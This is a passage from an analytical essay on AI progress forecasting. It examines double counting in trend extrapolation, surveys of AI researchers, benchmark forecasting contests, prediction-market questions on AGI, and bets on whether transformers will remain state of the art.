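The mixture is sound only if the five-year figure excludes new breakthroughs. If the forecaster got that figure by extending METR's trend since 2019, it already depends on further inventions on the scale of reasoning training. She would then be counting some worlds in which someone finds a new method as successes for existing methods, and counting them again in the other half of the mixture.

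The growth factors of Genewein and colleagues, which give a thousandfold gain in effective compute in 2.9 years, allow a rough estimate of the error. Suppose one large discovery produced 72 percent of the algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the share Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer. Without another such discovery, the algorithmic factor falls from 3 to about 1.36 a year, and the thousandfold gain takes 4.2 years. A forecaster who treats large discoveries as separate events should start from the slower rate, because adding a discovery on top of the factor of 3 would make the forecast date too early.

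Double counting can also make a date too late. Halstead considered whether unreliable judgement and poor alignment, meaning a failure to do what people intend, might hold back automated coders. He noted that these problems "should already be priced into the uplift trend", because they have limited the uplift so far. Counting them again would be a mistake unless judgement and alignment are going to get worse relative to other abilities. He thought that possible, since technical skill may improve faster than judgement.

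Models have never been able to learn continuously after release, but the length of the tasks they can complete has still grown. The past trend therefore already reflects how that limitation affects tasks of a few hours. It does not reflect the effect on jobs that last a year, because METR has no tasks that long. A forecaster can reasonably add a delay for those jobs, but should not also slow the projected trend for short tasks.

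Separating the two parts properly requires data on how much each past invention contributed, and the available data are poor. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of these contributions are very uncertain and cover only the period before reasoning models.

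## What researchers and forecasters predicted, and how it turned out

Because the data are so poor, forecasters often rely on researchers' judgement. Several surveys have asked AI researchers whether present methods are enough, and some older forecasts can now be checked because their target dates have passed.

### Whether researchers think present methods are enough

| Survey | Asked | Respondents | Result |
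|---|---|---|---|
| NLP Community Metasurvey | May and June 2022 | 480, mostly authors of recent papers on language processing | 17% agreed that scaling up established techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field |
| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | 475, of whom 67% were academics | 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI |
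| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough |

The most widely quoted figure is the 76 percent from a March 2025 report by 24 experienced researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of the survey's respondents were students, and 19 percent worked in corporate research. Respondents could choose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent answered on reasoning and 31 percent on robots and other AI with a body. If a similar share answered on AGI, the 76 percent is based on roughly 150 to 260 people.

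The phrase "current approaches" was ambiguous. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, while the AAAI study was under way, and respondents could have counted reasoning training as a current approach or as the kind of new idea that AGI needs. The question also set no date, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that the field has no formal definition of AGI, so nobody can say whether the 76 percent were right. The survey came before the ARC-AGI results of 2025 and 2026, which might have changed some answers.

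AAAI also asked about reasoning, and 61.8 percent of those who answered thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Language models have since become much better at reasoning without such a redesign. But they also write and run programs, which are symbolic, and AAAI gave no way to calculate what share of a system's techniques that represents.

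The 2022 survey of language researchers also asked them to guess how many of their colleagues agreed with the statement about scaling. Their average guess was 47 percent, nearly three times the true figure, perhaps because supporters of scaling were so prominent. Agreement might be higher today, but nobody has repeated the survey.

According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026 whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the researchers, 52.4 percent said a breakthrough is needed, 19.4 percent said current methods are enough, and 26.2 percent said they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle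 l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 percent thought a breakthrough was necessary for superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human experts.

The fall from 76 to 52 percent does not show that researchers have changed their minds, because the two surveys used different questions and sampled different kinds of people. Also, with only 103 respondents, chance alone could move the result by about ten points either way.

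In the Cybernews survey, 22.3 percent of respondents said AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. Together, these groups make up 66 percent of respondents. Since 52.4 percent think AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18 percent must think both that it needs one and that it is here or at most five years away. This supports Alexander's point that needing a new idea is no reason to assume a long wait. Asking researchers only whether AGI needs a breakthrough therefore reveals little about when they expect it.

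### Which inputs researchers credit

AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. In October 2023 it asked them to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if the field had had only half as much of one input. The inputs were researchers' effort, funding, training data, better algorithms and the falling price of compute. For the price of compute, "half" meant half the fall on a logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold fall would become a tenfold one.

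In the survey reported in the 2024 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents thought a slower fall in the price of compute would have reduced AI progress the most. They thought halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. The differences were modest, and the paper concludes that the answers are evidence against the common view that cheap computing dominates. It also warns that suspiciously many people answered 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

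The inputs also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that gains from algorithms depend on scale, so a field with less compute would also have gained less from algorithms. One respondent might attribute that loss to compute and another to algorithms. The results show that researchers consider all five inputs important, but are too rough to settle how much of the progress came from chips or from algorithms.

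In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 51.2 percent of participants thought unlimited computing resources alone would at least double the rate of progress. Participants also gave more than a 75 percent chance that a trend OpenAI described in 2018 would last ten more years. In that trend, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every three and a half months, or grew about elevenfold a year. Participants were far too optimistic about how fast compute would grow. Growth has since been closer to fourfold a year, and over eight years the difference compounds to a factor of nearly 3,000.

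### How the surveyed dates have moved

AI Impacts also asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It separately asks when machines could fully take over every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results up to 2023, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round.

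| Asked in | 50% chance for every task | Years away | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast in the first column barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The transformer had been published five years before that release, so most researchers seem to have revised their dates when they saw what the method could do, rather than when it was published.

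The two questions are about nearly the same thing, yet the answers are more than half a century apart. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half the participants named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance, and their answers put that date 17 years away. The others gave probabilities for fixed future years, and their answers put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the shift toward earlier dates between 2022 and 2023, but the shift is still real because AI Impacts asked in the same way each time.

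The sample is large but selective. For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, got a response rate of about 10 percent and analysed 1,580 replies. Its researchers think employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

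Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their predicted dates for when AI could do specific tasks earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. Compared with 2016, the dates were later for 15 of 18 tasks. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so in late 2022. They also expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but in 2023 researchers still predicted a future date.

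In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Grace and colleagues partly agree, describing their participants as experts in AI research who may lack skill in forecasting. But AI Impacts publishes the spread of answers, and dated probabilities can be checked later, unlike opinions about whether current approaches are enough.

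### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by the end of June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt published the first results in July 2022.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
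| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images that someone has altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH. The best score when the contest began was 6.9 percent, and Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50 percent as early as 2025. Google's model Minerva passed 50 percent on June 30, 2022, three years earlier than they expected.

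Google built Minerva from PaLM, a large general language model that scored 8.8 percent on the test. Training PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics raised its score to 33.6 percent. Having the model solve each problem many times and give its most common answer raised it to 50.3 percent. The forecasters' figure would therefore have been about right, even slightly high, for a bigger model alone. They missed the gains from two modest additions, neither of which was a new paradigm. Small improvements like these can make a forecast badly wrong if it considers only major discoveries.

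The forecasters were too optimistic on only one of the four tests, the one with altered images. In 2023 Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts for the second year. The Hypermind forecasts from 2021 were again too low for mathematics and exam questions. Metaculus users, who made their forecasts later, did much better, partly because they had already seen Minerva.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger tournament in 2022, whose participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' skill at predicting politics and economics evidently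 did not extend to AI, and the experts' knowledge of the field helped only a little.

FRI now surveys a standing panel of experts. In 2026 it said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. One of the panel's questions makes respondents choose among scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that they cannot choose "none". A researcher who expects language models to stall without a breakthrough, and so expects less progress than even the slow scenario describes, has no accurate answer to give, so the question could hide that opinion.

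Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Most forecasts about mathematics and written exams fit this pattern, but forecasts in other areas fit it less well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists and that it was obvious deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Forecasters have tended to predict dates that were too late for text tasks with easily checked answers, and too early for tasks that involve physical work or responsibility for patients.

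### Metaculus on "weakly general AI"

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can predict when the first "weakly general" AI system will become publicly known. To qualify, a single system must pass as human in a conversation test, answer common-sense questions, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the old video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts for this question and a more demanding one have shortened from roughly 50 years to five.

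Between August 2025 and July 2026 the median date moved later, to August 2028, although AI systems improved quickly over those months. This is partly because, with a constant arrival rate, the median date moves a year later every year even if nobody's view of AI has changed. A smaller shift would mean that forecasters had shortened the expected wait.

The conditions also make the question a poor measure of whether a breakthrough is needed. Developers have little commercial reason to enter a model in that kind of conversation test or to have it learn one game from 1984. A system could have all the required abilities for a year before anyone demonstrated them together, so the median partly reflects how long forecasters think that demonstration will take.

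### Forecasts of the breakthrough itself

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of the AAAI panel, is one of the very few people who have predicted when a new method would emerge. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, and added that somebody was probably already working on it.

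In his January 2024 scorecard, Brooks counted the prediction as correct. He wrote that the next big thing had arrived in 2023 in the form of ChatGPT and other large language models, and that the key paper dated from 2017. He admitted that a year earlier he had expected the next big thing to combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

The timing was impressive, but the grade is generous, because large language models are deep learning systems and so are hardly "beyond deep learning". On a strict reading, the prediction is still open and has little time left. Under Brooks's looser reading, he foresaw when the field would agree on a new direction but not what it would be. Popper's argument allows for that, but one success in a window of about four years could still easily be luck.

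Two other researchers, Jonathan Frankle (then at Harvard and the start-up MosaicML) and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, made a bet with clearer terms in 2022. Frankle bet that on January 1, 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in language processing, and Rush bet that it won't. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition.

Frankle is the favourite on both Metaculus and Manifold, but by different margins. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that transformers would still lead at 72 percent in October 2024 and 90 percent in February 2025. By November 2025, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) showed 98 percent, from only 19 forecasters. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, were much less sure, putting the chance at 56 percent in August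 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anyone who trusted the Metaculus figure could have expected to turn 64 units of play money into 100 within nine months, so the gap suggests that few traders were paying attention or that many worried about the question's wording.

The bet's wording leaves room for argument. According to a Manifold user who asked him, Rush accepts mixture-of-experts models as transformers if the experts are transformers. Hybrids are harder to classify. Jamba, for example, combines a few layers of attention, which transformers use to relate each word to the others, with many layers that carry a running memory forward, somewhat as an LSTM does. Companies also keep the designs of their best models secret, so the two men may have trouble finding out whether those models are transformers.

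If Frankle wins, that will show that the transformer lasted, but not that AI advanced without new ideas such as reasoning training. One Manifold trader stopped betting on Rush, expecting researchers to mostly give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. The transformer could last because few people are looking for a replacement, as one would expect from Alexander's account of the laboratories' incentives.

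A second market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, bears more directly on what AGI requires. It stood at 44 percent in February 2026. Under its rules, a model is a transformer if attention layers do most of the combining of information from different parts of the text, so a hybrid with only a few such layers would not count. Traders therefore thought it slightly more likely than not that the first AGI would not be a transformer, assuming it arrives before 2049. They could expect this without believing that AGI needs a replacement for the transformer, because a more efficient design could get there first.

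Sarma and colleagues complain that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration", meaning forecasts with known outcomes that show how far to trust a forecaster's probabilities. Forecasts of test scores can be checked every few months, but forecasts of breakthroughs take much longer to resolve. Suppose one forecaster is right about breakthroughs 90 percent of the time and another only half the time. The first is 1.8 times as likely as the second to get a single forecast right, and about 19 times as likely to get five right in a row. Five correct forecasts would therefore be good evidence of skill, but if ideas as important as the transformer arrive every nine years, collecting five outcomes would take 45 years. Asking more people about the same breakthrough would not shorten this much, because all their forecasts would depend on the same outcome.
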